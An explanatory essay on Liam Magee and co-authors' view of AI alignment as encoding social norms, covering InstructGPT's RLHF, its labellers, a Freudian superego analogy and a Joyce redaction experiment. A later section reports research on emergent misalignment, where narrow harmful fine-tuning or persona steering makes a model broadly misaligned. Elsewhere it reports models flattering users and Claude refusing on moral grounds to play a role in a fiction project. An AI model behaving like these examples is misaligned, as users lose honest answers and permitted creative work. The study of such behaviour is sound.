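# Liam Magee on AI alignment as the encoding of social norms

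## How do norms get into a language model, and whose are they?

Liam Magee is a social researcher who works on digital media, urban studies and, more recently, generative AI. He is a professor in the College of Education at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He was previously a principal research fellow at Western Sydney University's Institute for Culture and Society, according to his College of Education staff profile, *Liam Magee* (2024). He has a first degree in English and philosophy from the University of Melbourne and a doctorate in global studies, social sciences and planning from the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology.

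Magee's argument about AI alignment rests mainly on two co-written articles. In *Structured Like a Language Model*, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) interview a chatbot as if it were a person and compare its training to the formation of a superego, Freud's name for the rules a person has internalised. The article appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in the journal *Big Data & Society* a year later. In *The problem of alignment*, Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) treat alignment as a way of regulating language, and try it out on a passage from James Joyce's *Ulysses*.

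In the usual technical sense, alignment means making a model behave as some people intend or value. Hristova, Magee and Soldatic use the word more broadly, for any attempt to find or impose rules on the relation between language and automation. Both articles focus on whose intentions and values the model follows. Particular people in particular jobs decide what a good answer looks like, and training turns their decisions into numbers inside the model. Both articles argue that engineers describe alignment too simply, as a technical correction, when it is also a social process with a history and a paid workforce. Neither concludes that alignment is misguided.

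### From web text to a tuned model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. In pre-training, developers run an enormous amount of writing through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions come closer to what people wrote. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

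Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation helps the person typing. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments. That is a plausible continuation of a web page that starts with a story assignment, but it is useless to someone who wants a story.

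Hristova and colleagues describe this gap as one between statistical and social norms. A statistical norm is whatever is most probable in the training text, while a social norm is what people consider acceptable to say. Racist abuse can be statistically ordinary but socially deviant, and alignment is meant to move the model's output from the statistical norm towards the social one.

Both articles discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first article's case is InstructGPT, the 2022 version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built with this method. First, contractors, whom OpenAI calls labellers, wrote demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a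 response and outputs a single number. The difference between two responses' rewards is the predicted log odds that a labeller will prefer one to the other. A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

In the last step OpenAI ran about 31,000 customer prompts through the model that had imitated the demonstrations, scored the responses with the reward model, and adjusted the weights to push the scores up. Pushed too far, this produces responses that score well without being good, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the quantity to maximise is

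$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting or reference model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one gathers everything into a single logarithm, the expression becomes a constant minus $\beta$ times a measure of the distance between $\pi$ and one particular distribution. The best possible $\pi$ is therefore that distribution itself:

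$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ just rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In words, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let $\beta$ be 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the least likely response becomes the most likely. With a much stronger penalty, $\beta = 10$, the same rewards would barely change the probabilities, which would be about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

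An exponential is never zero, so in this idealised picture tuning shifts probability between responses without eliminating any of them. The response with the lowest reward still has an 18% chance. Real training only approximates the formula, and the released InstructGPT's objective also included a term to protect its performance on ordinary text. But the measurements by Ouyang and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This is surely partly because InstructGPT follows instructions better. Still, the tuned model remained capable of abuse, which matters for the comparison with a superego.

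### The people behind the numbers

Human judgement enters the formula through the reference model and the reward. The reference model reflects the habits of everyone whose writing OpenAI trained it on, including the labellers who wrote demonstrations, while the reward reflects the rankings. Magee and colleagues trace the people behind the reference model, the reward and the software around the finished model. They describe the outcome as a condensation of "variegated, uneven, hierarchical, and selective" social desires.

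The norms start with the people who write web text, but the preprint misidentifies the source of much of that text. It describes GPT-3's training data as including "two large public archives of content scraped from Reddit", the discussion site. One, which it calls CommonCore, supposedly held direct posts, and the other, WebText2, held pages that Reddit users had linked to. It credits Reddit's thousands of niche forums with GPT-3's ability to respond to almost anything. The first archive is really Common Crawl, a general crawl of the web, and Brown and colleagues give it 60% of the training mix. WebText2 supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The preprint is right that WebText2 consists of linked pages. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a link needed at least 3 "karma", Reddit's score for votes, for its page to be included. In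 the abstract of the journal version, *Structured like a language model* (2023), Magee, Arora and Munn speak only of competing desires "articulated through the internet and harvested into training data", which is true whether the text came mainly from Reddit or from the wider web.

Reddit did matter in how Brown and colleagues filtered and weighted their training data. To thin out Common Crawl, they trained a classifier to tell good documents from the raw crawl, using WebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good ones. They kept mostly the pages that scored highly, and filtering reduced the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also drew more often on the collections they thought better, so WebText2 supplied more than a fifth of the training examples despite holding less than 4% of the available tokens.

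So GPT-3's training data reflected Reddit users' conversation less than the preprint implies, and their taste in links more. The authors have to give up their picture of a model trained on forum chatter, but the correction probably helps their argument. They also call the training text a "distorted sampling" of society, and the filter is much better evidence for that than the forums were, because through it somebody's idea of good writing shaped the model before any labeller ranked a response.

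After the web writers come OpenAI's customers, who typed prompts into a test page called the Playground, and the labellers. Magee and colleagues say that the labellers' own prompts supplemented the customers'. In the first step it was the other way round, as the counts of training prompts in Ouyang and colleagues show:

| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
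| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The figure of 11,295 is somewhat inflated, because OpenAI built several training examples from a single labeller's instruction. Even so, contractors wrote the answers and most of the questions when OpenAI first trained the model on example answers. What customers wanted influenced the training mainly afterwards.

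OpenAI hired about 40 of these contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, two firms that supply freelance and data-labelling work. The company described them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35. To choose the contractors, OpenAI's researchers labelled texts for sensitive content and ranked some model responses, then measured how far each candidate agreed with them, using a soft cut-off of 75%. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Those hired followed the researchers' written instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room.

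OpenAI's researchers score the labellers against the researchers' own judgement, and the labellers then score the model. Magee and colleagues find a "strange echo" in this, because OpenAI's account of training its contractors could pass for an account of training the model. The selection procedure supports their observation.

The effect of this selection is harder to judge. The chosen labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same firms without screening them, and their agreement rate was about 77%. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at roughly the same rate as the first group. This suggests that the model had not just learned preferences peculiar to the 40 people OpenAI selected.

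But these are averages over mostly mundane requests, such as drafting, brainstorming and answering questions. Contractors marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive and 1% as asking for a moral judgement. People can agree about most summaries and still disagree about nearly everything in ethics, so 73% agreement across the whole set doesn't show whether they agreed on moral questions. OpenAI also sent most comparisons to only one labeller, to save money. On a contested prompt, then, the norm that reached the reward model may have been one person's opinion at the time.

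### The customer assistant

OpenAI gave the labellers written instructions that a response should be helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each that included clear language, kindness and avoiding damage to the environment. These aims conflict, so for borderline cases OpenAI told labellers to ask which response they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

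Magee and colleagues build a good deal on this sentence. A labeller who follows it settles a moral doubt by imagining a service encounter with what they call a "mythical customer persona", and a good answer is one that would satisfy that customer. They therefore describe the tuned model's weights as a translation of "capitalist-social judgements" about what it means to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The judgements are social because people make them about how one ought to speak to others, and capitalist, on this reading, because a company that sells access to a model pays contractors to decide what its customers would like.

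The customer-assistant rule comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, when labellers compared finished models. Those instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. While labellers were producing the training data, however, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say that the evaluation reflects what they really care about. The rule is therefore better evidence of the standard OpenAI held the model to than of the signal that shaped its weights. This probably doesn't weaken the argument much, since putting helpfulness to the user first is, if anything, closer to customer service.

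Another detail in OpenAI's paper supports the description of its labelling instructions as "capitalist". Early in the project, labellers marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with more concrete ones, including whether the response was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A standard based on a commercial role thus partly replaced a moral one. But other questions asked about sexual or violent content and about denigrating a protected class, and these can be explained without a theory of capitalism. "Capitalist" describes one strong strand in the instructions, though the phrase implies that it describes them all.

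The critics and OpenAI disagree less than one might expect about whose norms these are. Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to whom they are aligning the models to. They name the labellers, and also themselves and by proxy OpenAI, because they wrote the instructions. They also name OpenAI's customers, who they say represent neither all users nor everyone the models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that it had seeded with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they say that no one can train a system to suit everybody at once.

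Much of what Magee and colleagues know about the chain comes from this same paper. They add an account of how the chain's members relate to one another. Ouyang and colleagues list influences side by side, while Magee and colleagues describe researchers turning customers' wishes into instructions that contractors in precarious work carry out.

### After training, and out of sight

Norms can also enter after the model is trained. OpenAI checked prompts and responses while people used the service, and Magee and colleagues think it probably used something like its moderation model, which scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Developers who built on InstructGPT chose how random and how long its responses could be, and often wrote an opening description of the character it should play. Users then steered it with every message. Unlike RLHF, a filter or a prompt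 leaves the model's weights unchanged. Magee and colleagues group all these influences into a single stage of "modification / moderation", which fairly describes what a user encounters but obscures whether a given norm is in the weights, a filter or a prompt. The location matters because a developer can delete an opening description immediately, while removing a preference that training has spread across billions of weights takes more training.

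Hristova and colleagues are more interested in who does the work and what they earn. They borrow the word "fauxtomation" from the writer Astra Taylor, who uses it for automation that is marketed as autonomous but still relies on routine, badly paid human labour. Their examples are microworkers in Kenya and the unpaid users of ChatGPT. They cite a 2023 *Time* investigation whose headline gave the Kenyan workers' pay as under $2 an hour. OpenAI says it may use ChatGPT users' conversations for training.

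The Kenyan case should not be taken to describe InstructGPT's labelling, because the headline concerns work to make ChatGPT less toxic, and Ouyang and colleagues place their labellers mainly outside Kenya. They also thank the labellers by name, and report that the 19 who answered a survey mostly enjoyed the task and thought the pay fair. An employer's survey of fewer than half its contractors is weak evidence, but it suggests that conditions varied a good deal between labelling jobs. The broader point holds up better, which is that users never see the labellers and so have little reason to think of a chatbot's polite refusal as something a paid worker once preferred to the alternatives.

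Hristova and colleagues also say that contract work and user feedback, once pooled in training, produce "a separate human averaging effect", which lies on top of the statistical averages from pre-training and disturbs them. That matches how a reward model works, since OpenAI fitted one set of scores to everyone's rankings. Ouyang and colleagues write that the average preference may be the wrong target where labellers disagree. They add that one might want to give more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group, but InstructGPT's reward model had no such weighting.

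## Does alignment work like a superego?

In InstructGPT, a small set of judgements about acceptable speech has to control what the model learned from a very large body of text. Magee and colleagues compare this to Freud's account of the mind, in which a smaller part censors a larger one.

### Id, superego and ego

Freud divided the personality into three parts: the id, which consists of drives; the superego, whose rules come largely from parents; and the ego, which has to deal with the outside world and the demands of the other two. In his account, repression keeps an unacceptable wish out of awareness without destroying it, so the wish comes back indirectly, in dreams, slips of the tongue and symptoms.

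In the comparison, the base model is the id, or the unconscious, because it associates everything in its training text, from social media archives to scientific papers. Instruction tuning, with its rewards and penalties, is the superego. The ego is whatever determines how the system deals with a particular user, which for the authors includes the interface, the prompt, the settings and OpenAI's live moderation.

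By repression, Magee and his co-authors mean that tuning lowers the probability of socially unacceptable responses. This censorship happens inside the network that produces the text, whereas most moderation systems inspect text from outside. They give this difference as a main reason for taking the comparison with the superego seriously. It makes their treatment of live moderation awkward, because live moderation is an external filter. They count it as part of the ego in their discussion, but in their conclusion they group it with fine-tuning as part of the censoring authority.

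They also have a historical reason. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that psychoanalysis had encouraged AI researchers to build systems out of separate interacting parts. In the 1950s, the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan used a Markov model, an early and very simple kind of language model, to illustrate how the unconscious combines and substitutes words. This history explains why psychoanalytic vocabulary fits so readily, but it isn't evidence that a tuned model works like a mind.

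### Two parties to satisfy

In Magee and colleagues' Lacanian version, the bot answers to two parties at once. One is the user, whose wishes the bot has to work out from the prompt. The other is the Big Other, Lacan's name for the impersonal order of language, rules and authority that people address and answer to. Magee and colleagues identify the Big Other with the tuned weights, which set the terms on which the bot can please anyone. They add that the demand to be a well-behaved customer assistant organises all the other demands, which makes it what Lacan called a Master-Signifier.

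A user may want something that the bot's training discouraged. The authors describe what sometimes follows this conflict as transference, meaning that the bot's commitments shift from the rules of its training to the user's wishes. In psychoanalysis, transference means that patients direct at the analyst feelings that belong to earlier figures in their lives. The authors use the word loosely, because the bot replaces an old commitment rather than repeating an old relationship.

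Countertransference is the analyst's own emotional response to the patient, and the authors use the word for their reactions to the bot. They were reluctant to call it "it". While they waited for a reply, they imagined it thinking and typing, though they knew the delay came from the network. When it answered that it didn't know, they felt some sympathy. They held short debriefing sessions after long conversations, and they recommend preparation, supervision and debriefing for other researchers doing similar work. The evidence is firmer here than for the other borrowed terms, because the authors could report their own reactions.

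The authors call this an intentional and fictional projection of subjectivity. They treat the chatbot as a subject in order to interview and interpret it, but they explicitly don't attribute sentience or consciousness to it. They place their conversations closer to "fictocriticism", criticism that uses fictional devices, than to clinical analysis. They adopt the pretence because it offers a way to discuss bias and harm that falls between benchmark scores and broad social critique, and because critics who insist only that a chatbot is a statistical parrot may overlook how strongly people respond to one.

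### Zhang, Ali and Maria

Magee and colleagues interviewed text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI released in January 2022, through a chatbot they built on the messaging service Discord. They created three characters, each with a short opening description that repeated one of OpenAI's three aims. Zhang was helpful, Ali was truthful, and Maria avoided doing harm. Their preprint includes some details missing from the published article. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of them interviewed each bot, starting with a common script in which they asked for its consent, permission to record, and a description of its personality. One interviewer then kept to open questions while the other probed the limits of the bot's assigned virtue.

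Zhang's answers were tentative, deferential and agreeable, and used short words even though the description made Zhang an expert. Ali would not accept deception in any scenario, and even denied that a chatbot programmed to lie would still be a chatbot. Maria at first answered questions about harm mostly by expressing uncertainty. Leading questions eventually moved all three bots away from the commitments in their instructions.

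Magee and colleagues read these shifts as evidence of a struggle between trained rules and other desires, whether from the base model or from the interviewer. The transcripts support little of that reading. The authors give excerpts without counting how often a bot kept its commitment or gave way. At a temperature of 0.8, the same question can produce different answers, so a reader can't tell whether an exchange is typical or a chance result. They report some consistency across repeated conversations, but give no figures.

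Magee and colleagues didn't put the same questions to GPT-3 without instruction tuning. If tuning acts as a superego, the tuned model should resist where the base model doesn't. Without the base model's answers, we can't tell how much of the resistance came from tuning and how much from the instruction to be truthful in the bot's description. They acknowledge the danger of circularity, but reply that a description of at most a few hundred words is tiny beside a model with more than 100 billion weights. But a description's influence doesn't depend on its size relative to the model, and they write in the preprint that early exchanges "work powerfully to orient" the bot.

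Agreeableness might explain most of what is left. During their first, informal conversations, the authors noticed that the bot tended to agree with their opinions, and their later questions invited agreement at each step. They emphasize one answer in which Ali justified lying by appealing to the greater good, a position they say they had never suggested so explicitly. However, the interviewer had brought up the greater good earlier in the same excerpt.

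Agreeableness is largely a product of tuning, so it is questionable evidence of an id. Zhang agreed to be unhelpful because the interviewer said this would help, and the authors remark that Zhang was still being helpful. Maria chose honesty over avoiding harm, but both are OpenAI's aims. In both cases the conflict was within the superego. The toxic text that InstructGPT produced when Ouyang and colleagues requested it is better evidence that the tuned model kept what its training discouraged.

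Ali, a bot instructed to be truthful, also insisted through a long exchange on having been "in class last week". The authors call this an impressive degree of resistance, but it deserves a less generous reading because the class was fictional. Ali was defending something it had made up, which suggests that it had learned to sound truthful much better than it had learned to be truthful.

### A superego without a subject?

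Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, also work from Lacan. They accept that the comparison may be accurate in a purely formal sense, but they think it leaves out what makes someone a psychoanalytic subject. On their account, a human being becomes a subject through being born into a world of language and rules, through early experience and relationships with other people, and through the conflicts and traumas that repression responds to, none of which a chatbot has been through.

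Black and Johanssen's second objection is that Magee and his co-authors confuse symbolic authority with a neural network by treating a set of weights as the same thing as Lacan's Big Other. The Big Other is inconsistent and incomplete, and its authority depends on people who can also question it, whereas a set of weights is a definite object that works whether or not anyone believes in it.

Black and Johanssen would instead treat the chatbot as an embodiment of the Big Other for its users. People approach ChatGPT as something that is supposed to know, partly because it answers every question. Its mistakes don't disqualify it from this role, since Lacan's Big Other is lacking too. On this view, users who try to trick it into breaking its rules are provoking an authority in the hope of finding that it exists. Black and Johanssen read the conversation with Maria this way, so the interviewers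 become the ones who need interpreting.

Magee and colleagues answer much of the first objection with their own caveats. They say that InstructGPT has no biography, no body that it recognises and no formative childhood scene, and that the automated subject "is precisely that which has no desire". The published wording is also more careful than the preprint's. In the preprint, InstructGPT "can undergo a kind of repression", while in the article it "simulates having undergone" one. But they also write in the article that the bot desires the user's approval, so Black and Johanssen had some reason to take the language literally. The caveats also weaken the comparison with the superego. Without drives, childhood and desire, all that remains of Freud's theory is that a small part of a system regulates a large one, which is also true of a thermostat and a boiler.

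The critics have found a real mistake in how the article uses the term "Big Other", but it can be fixed. The article calls the weights the Big Other, but in the same sentence calls them a translation of social judgements, and soon afterwards it relates the Big Other to the economic system that funds InstructGPT. The preprint names OpenAI, its labelling instructions, its critics and its customers, which are much closer to what Lacan meant. The authors could instead write that the weights record some of the Big Other's demands, without losing anything their argument needs.

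Black and Johanssen's alternative also has weaknesses. Its evidence is a handful of exchanges and a general reference to enthusiastic social media posts. They also say that developers programmed Maria to respond as she did, and that her answers therefore reveal the developers' desires. But OpenAI adjusted weights according to labellers' rankings; nobody wrote the answers themselves, and some were presumably answers OpenAI didn't want. A theory of whose desires a chatbot expresses has to allow for this difference between what developers want and what the chatbot says. Magee and his co-authors allow for it better because they describe a chain of writers, labellers and customers.

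Both sides care most about what happens between a person and a chatbot, so they are closer than the dispute suggests. Magee and his co-authors want to know how a simulation of repression affects the conversation, and they say outright that they aren't trying to uncover what the machine has repressed.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, a talk he gave in Munich in May 2026, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek suggests that AI agents may have a superego but no unconscious, as Lacan said of dogs. He argues that there is no unconscious without a subject, because the same repression creates both. On that view, tuning could still install rules, but the base model would not be an id for them to repress. Žižek also denies that AI agents contain a Master-Signifier, which directly contradicts the authors' claim about the customer assistant. He uses the superego to describe the user's experience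 instead, saying that AI feels to its users like a maternal superego that orders them to enjoy themselves, so that they always want to ask one more question. He offers this as an interpretation, without any study of users.

### Does tuning hide traits or select among them?

Whether "repression" is a good word for what tuning does is partly an empirical question. Making a behaviour less likely isn't enough to count as repression, because all training makes something less likely. Pre-training made GPT-3 very unlikely to produce gibberish, for example, but we wouldn't call that repression. The word implies that an organised trait survives beneath the model's visible behaviour. Tuning might instead remove the trait altogether, or it might select one pattern of behaviour from the many that the model can produce, without the others exerting pressure on its output.

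Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, provides evidence on this from a different kind of tuning. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training an aligned model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf asked whether the training creates this wider tendency or draws on something already in the model.

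The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights and was already instruction-tuned. It represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Nadaf ran the same response through it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the words of the response were identical, the difference in the numbers reflected how the prompt had described the speaker. From these differences Nadaf extracted a "persona subspace", a small set of directions along which the numbers moved. Before any harmful training, the subspaces from four unrelated subject areas already overlapped by 0.513, on a scale where chance would give about 0.0008.

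Nadaf then intervened on the subspace, with a larger model judging the answers:

- Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow bad data made 27.7% of answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's internal activity throughout the training, the figure was 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference.
- Adding the persona signal to the model without any harmful training produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the strongest dose. A random signal of the same strength had no such effect.
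- Three attempts to edit the trait out of the weights afterwards left it in place. In the clearest case, about 97% of the signal re-formed inside the subspace that Nadaf had cleared.

These results are evidence against the view that alignment removes unacceptable material from a model. An aligned model could still represent a reckless speaker, and could behave like one when something pushed its activity in that direction. To this extent the results support Magee and his co-authors, whose argument requires that such material survive tuning.

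These results fit selection better than repression, though. On this reading, harmful fine-tuning changes which of the available characters the model plays. Freud inferred repression from slips and symptoms, but before the harmful training, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts on a standard set of questions. A model also needs some way to represent reckless speakers to make sense of text about them, much as a novelist can write a murderer without holding back an urge to kill.

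Nadaf studied only one model of one size. The intervention that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have worked partly by blocking the training as a whole. The most important limit for the comparison with Freud is that the model was already instruction-tuned when Nadaf first examined it. The reckless persona might date from pre-training, as it should if it corresponds to the id, or instruction tuning might have helped form it by teaching the model a contrast between careful and careless speakers. Looking for the same subspace in the base version of Qwen would help decide between these explanations.

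### Staging the superego

Magee returned to Freud in *The Drama Machine* (Magee, Arora and colleagues, 2024), written with a partly new group of co-authors. They call the InstructGPT experiments "limited" and revise the original comparison. They now see the base model as an unconscious hybrid of ego and id, with instruction tuning still as the superego. They compare reward in training to the pleasure of obeying a parent, and its absence to guilt. They point out that this correspondence holds only during training. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so the character a chatbot presents stays much the same however long the conversation.

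Their remedy was to move the superego out of the model's weights and into a separate model. One language model, the Ego, talks to a user played by another model. The Superego model is hidden from the user and can rewrite the Ego's basic instructions, reword the user's messages before the Ego receives them, or criticise the Ego's draft replies. It also plays the id, in keeping with Freud's view that the superego draws on the id's passions. The id had previously been identified with the base model, and no experimental result forced the change. The Freudian parts seem to be roles that they can reassign as a project requires, which is useful for designing characters but makes the comparison hard to refute.

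The authors tried the system on a detective story and on an interview with Jenny, a bitter fifty-year-old woman. Without the Superego, Jenny became enthusiastic and grateful over ten exchanges. This kind of uplifting arc appeared often, whatever model or settings the authors chose, and they attribute it to training for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also describe flattery as a trait that models acquire while learning to be helpful, which supports explaining the earlier interviews by the models' agreeableness.

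The second Jenny had a Superego called Cleo. When the interviewer asked kindly about Jenny's lemon bars, Cleo recast the question as a search for weaknesses to exploit, and Jenny ended the conversation. Her closing note described her as a fortress. This Jenny is certainly less predictable than the first, but a hidden adviser that rewrites friendly questions as hostile ones would probably make any character defensive. Magee and colleagues themselves ask how much of the change comes from their choice of prompts and models, and they describe the work as exploratory.

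They also had trouble casting the roles. Heavily aligned commercial models kept interrupting the drama with warnings, and Claude, Anthropic's model, often refused on moral grounds to play the Superego, which they note is ironic. These refusals are a clearer case of trained-in rules overriding an instruction than anything in the conversations with Zhang, Ali and Maria, because here the instruction conflicted with the training.

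## What does alignment do to language?

The comparison with a superego is about what a tuned model avoids saying. In *The problem of alignment*, Hristova and colleagues examine the text it does produce. They argue that alignment steers language towards efficient communication and away from ambiguity and strangeness, and that users also change how they write. Their theory of why this happens is more convincing than their experiment, and studies comparing base and aligned models support some of the theory.

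### A second norm on top of the first

According to Hristova and colleagues, RLHF keeps the statistical norm that a base model has learned and adds a social norm on top, so one system contains two competing standards. This helps explain why people complain both that chatbots are too conventional and that they aren't conventional enough.

The authors call the second layer "statistics as ideology". They distinguish between statistics that simply come out of operations on data and results that somebody imagines and wants. A reward score records what OpenAI and its labellers hoped the model would say, although it looks similar to a word frequency because a computer works out both numbers from examples.

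Their example confuses the two layers. They say OpenAI uses "perplexity" to measure how well a model complies with expectations of correct linguistic behaviour. But perplexity measures how badly a model predicts existing text, so it belongs to the statistical norm. A model could have excellent perplexity on text from a racist forum. The reward score would have been a much better example.

They find an alternative in the Moscow School, a group of Soviet linguists and mathematicians formed in 1956, and in related Soviet work that treated structure and probability together. Mark Dolukhanov, who studied telecommunications, held that the structure of a language limits which sounds can combine, and that researchers discover this structure by counting. The linguist Lev Zinder added that some sequences are likely because of grammar and others, such as "starry night", because of meaning. A language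 model also learns a kind of structure from counting, but it may not be the structure people use. The authors conclude that alignment has no separate set of rules to work on and can only adjust the probabilities.

They take from the psychoanalyst and literary theorist Julia Kristeva the idea that a speaker always negotiates between a system of linguistic and social rules and a system of bodily drives, which an infant has before it can speak and which persist in an adult's speech. Kristeva thought that experimental writing like Joyce's lets the drives disturb the rules. A good reader of Joyce hears the sound of a sentence as well as its sense, and they think an aligned model reduces both to one kind of value.

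This is what they mean when they call alignment "one-dimensional" and compare it to nineteenth-century medicine. According to the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, doctors of that period treated illness as too much or too little of something normal, which they could correct by changing the amount. The authors see the same approach in the word "hallucination", which presents a model's false statements as a symptom to reduce. The comparison fits toxicity well, because developers do measure and reduce it. It is less persuasive as a criticism of work on factual errors, where a simple target often seems right, since nobody loses anything if a model stops inventing court cases.

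### From Buck Mulligan to [Entity]

The authors tested these ideas in 2023 on ChatGPT, running GPT-4. They first tried Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, but ChatGPT recognised it and treated it as a classic. So they switched to the opening of *Ulysses*, in which Buck Mulligan comes up the stairs with his shaving things, raises the bowl and intones the Latin words that begin the Catholic Mass.

They asked ChatGPT to redact the passage "in accordance with the rules of textual output originally assigned to you". Next they asked it to list its changes. They then repeated both requests on the new version, and went on until ChatGPT either said that nothing needed changing or produced two nearly identical versions in a row. The process took at least six rounds, and the text became more abstract throughout:

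| Joyce | Successive replacements |
|---|---|
| Buck Mulligan | Person A; Entity A; Entity; Being; [Entity] |
| held the bowl aloft and intoned | held the object aloft and intoned; lifted an object and uttered; elevated an element and created a sound |
| *Introibo ad altare Dei* | [Quote]; [Communication] |

In Joyce's version, a man mocks a priest while shaving, and the joke depends on the bowl and the Latin. When "object" replaces the bowl and "[Quote]" replaces the Latin, the joke is lost, although the passage still describes someone lifting something and making a noise. The authors compare this to a form of aphasia that the linguist Roman Jakobson described, in which people lose specific words and fall back on general ones like "thing".

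They then asked ChatGPT to make the stripped version more creative, so that it would read like literary fiction. The first result was a pirate story about a Captain Thorn. Later attempts produced what the authors call fantasy, sorcery and ghost stories. Each kept the passage's basic sequence of events, in which a figure appears in a cloak, raises something, speaks, pauses and shouts "Forward" twice. The authors suggest that ChatGPT produced these genres because they are common online.

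They conclude that an aligned model reduces a text's ambivalence and, with it, some of its meaning. In a conference abstract, Hristova and colleagues write that the model "smoothed over" the passage's literariness.

### Did ChatGPT flatten Joyce or do as it was told?

To redact a document ordinarily means to remove sensitive material from it. ChatGPT replaced the names and the quotation first, and its list of changes described them as "sensitive information". A competent clerk would do the same if given that instruction. "Redact" also has an older sense, to edit a text for publication, which seems closer to what the authors had in mind, but nothing in the prompt indicated this sense.

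Hristova and colleagues left the word undefined on purpose. In the preprint, they explain that they wanted to see what ChatGPT would identify as anomalous. In the published article, they add that a vague request resembles casual use, where the effects of alignment should show. But hardly anyone casually asks a chatbot to redact a novel according to its original rules. The prompt also implies that such rules exist and that the passage breaks them. Repeating it implies that the last attempt didn't go far enough, so a compliant model would keep finding things to remove. I think this compliance explains most of the change from "Person A" to "[Entity]".

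By the time of the attempted restoration, the text had been stripped of the bowl, the Latin and Mulligan, so no reader could have recovered them. The pirates and ghosts show what ChatGPT wrote by default when someone asked for literary fiction, but they don't show that it failed to restore Joyce. The preprint and the article also give identical text for the "fantasy" and "sorcery" versions, without comment, so readers have three different stories instead of four. This may be a copying mistake, or ChatGPT may have repeated itself word for word.

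With one passage, one model and no base model, the experiment can't separate obedience from flattening. Some fairly cheap controls could:

- Ask the model to "edit" or "proofread" the passage. If the names survive, the word "redact" was responsible for removing them.
- Ask it to redact a plainly written passage. If that text becomes just as abstract, ChatGPT wasn't reacting to Joyce's strangeness.
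- Give a base model a few examples of edited text and then the Joyce passage, and compare its version with that of the aligned model built from it. This would need a family such as Llama, whose developer, Meta, releases both.
- Run every version many times, in fresh conversations, to find out how much varies by chance.

Obedience is a product of alignment, since a base model would often continue the passage instead. So the experiment does show that tuned models will follow an odd instruction a very long way, but that is a different claim from the one about lost ambiguity.

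### How one-dimensional is a single number?

The authors complain in part that everything in an aligned model stays at the level of numeric weights. This is equally true of the base model, so it can't explain what alignment in particular does to language. Their criticism would be better aimed at the reward.

A reward model gives each response one number, so it ranks any two responses to a prompt, however different their merits. The scores also don't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the labellers strongly prefer Joyce's sentence and half strongly prefer a plain one, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if none of them had a preference.

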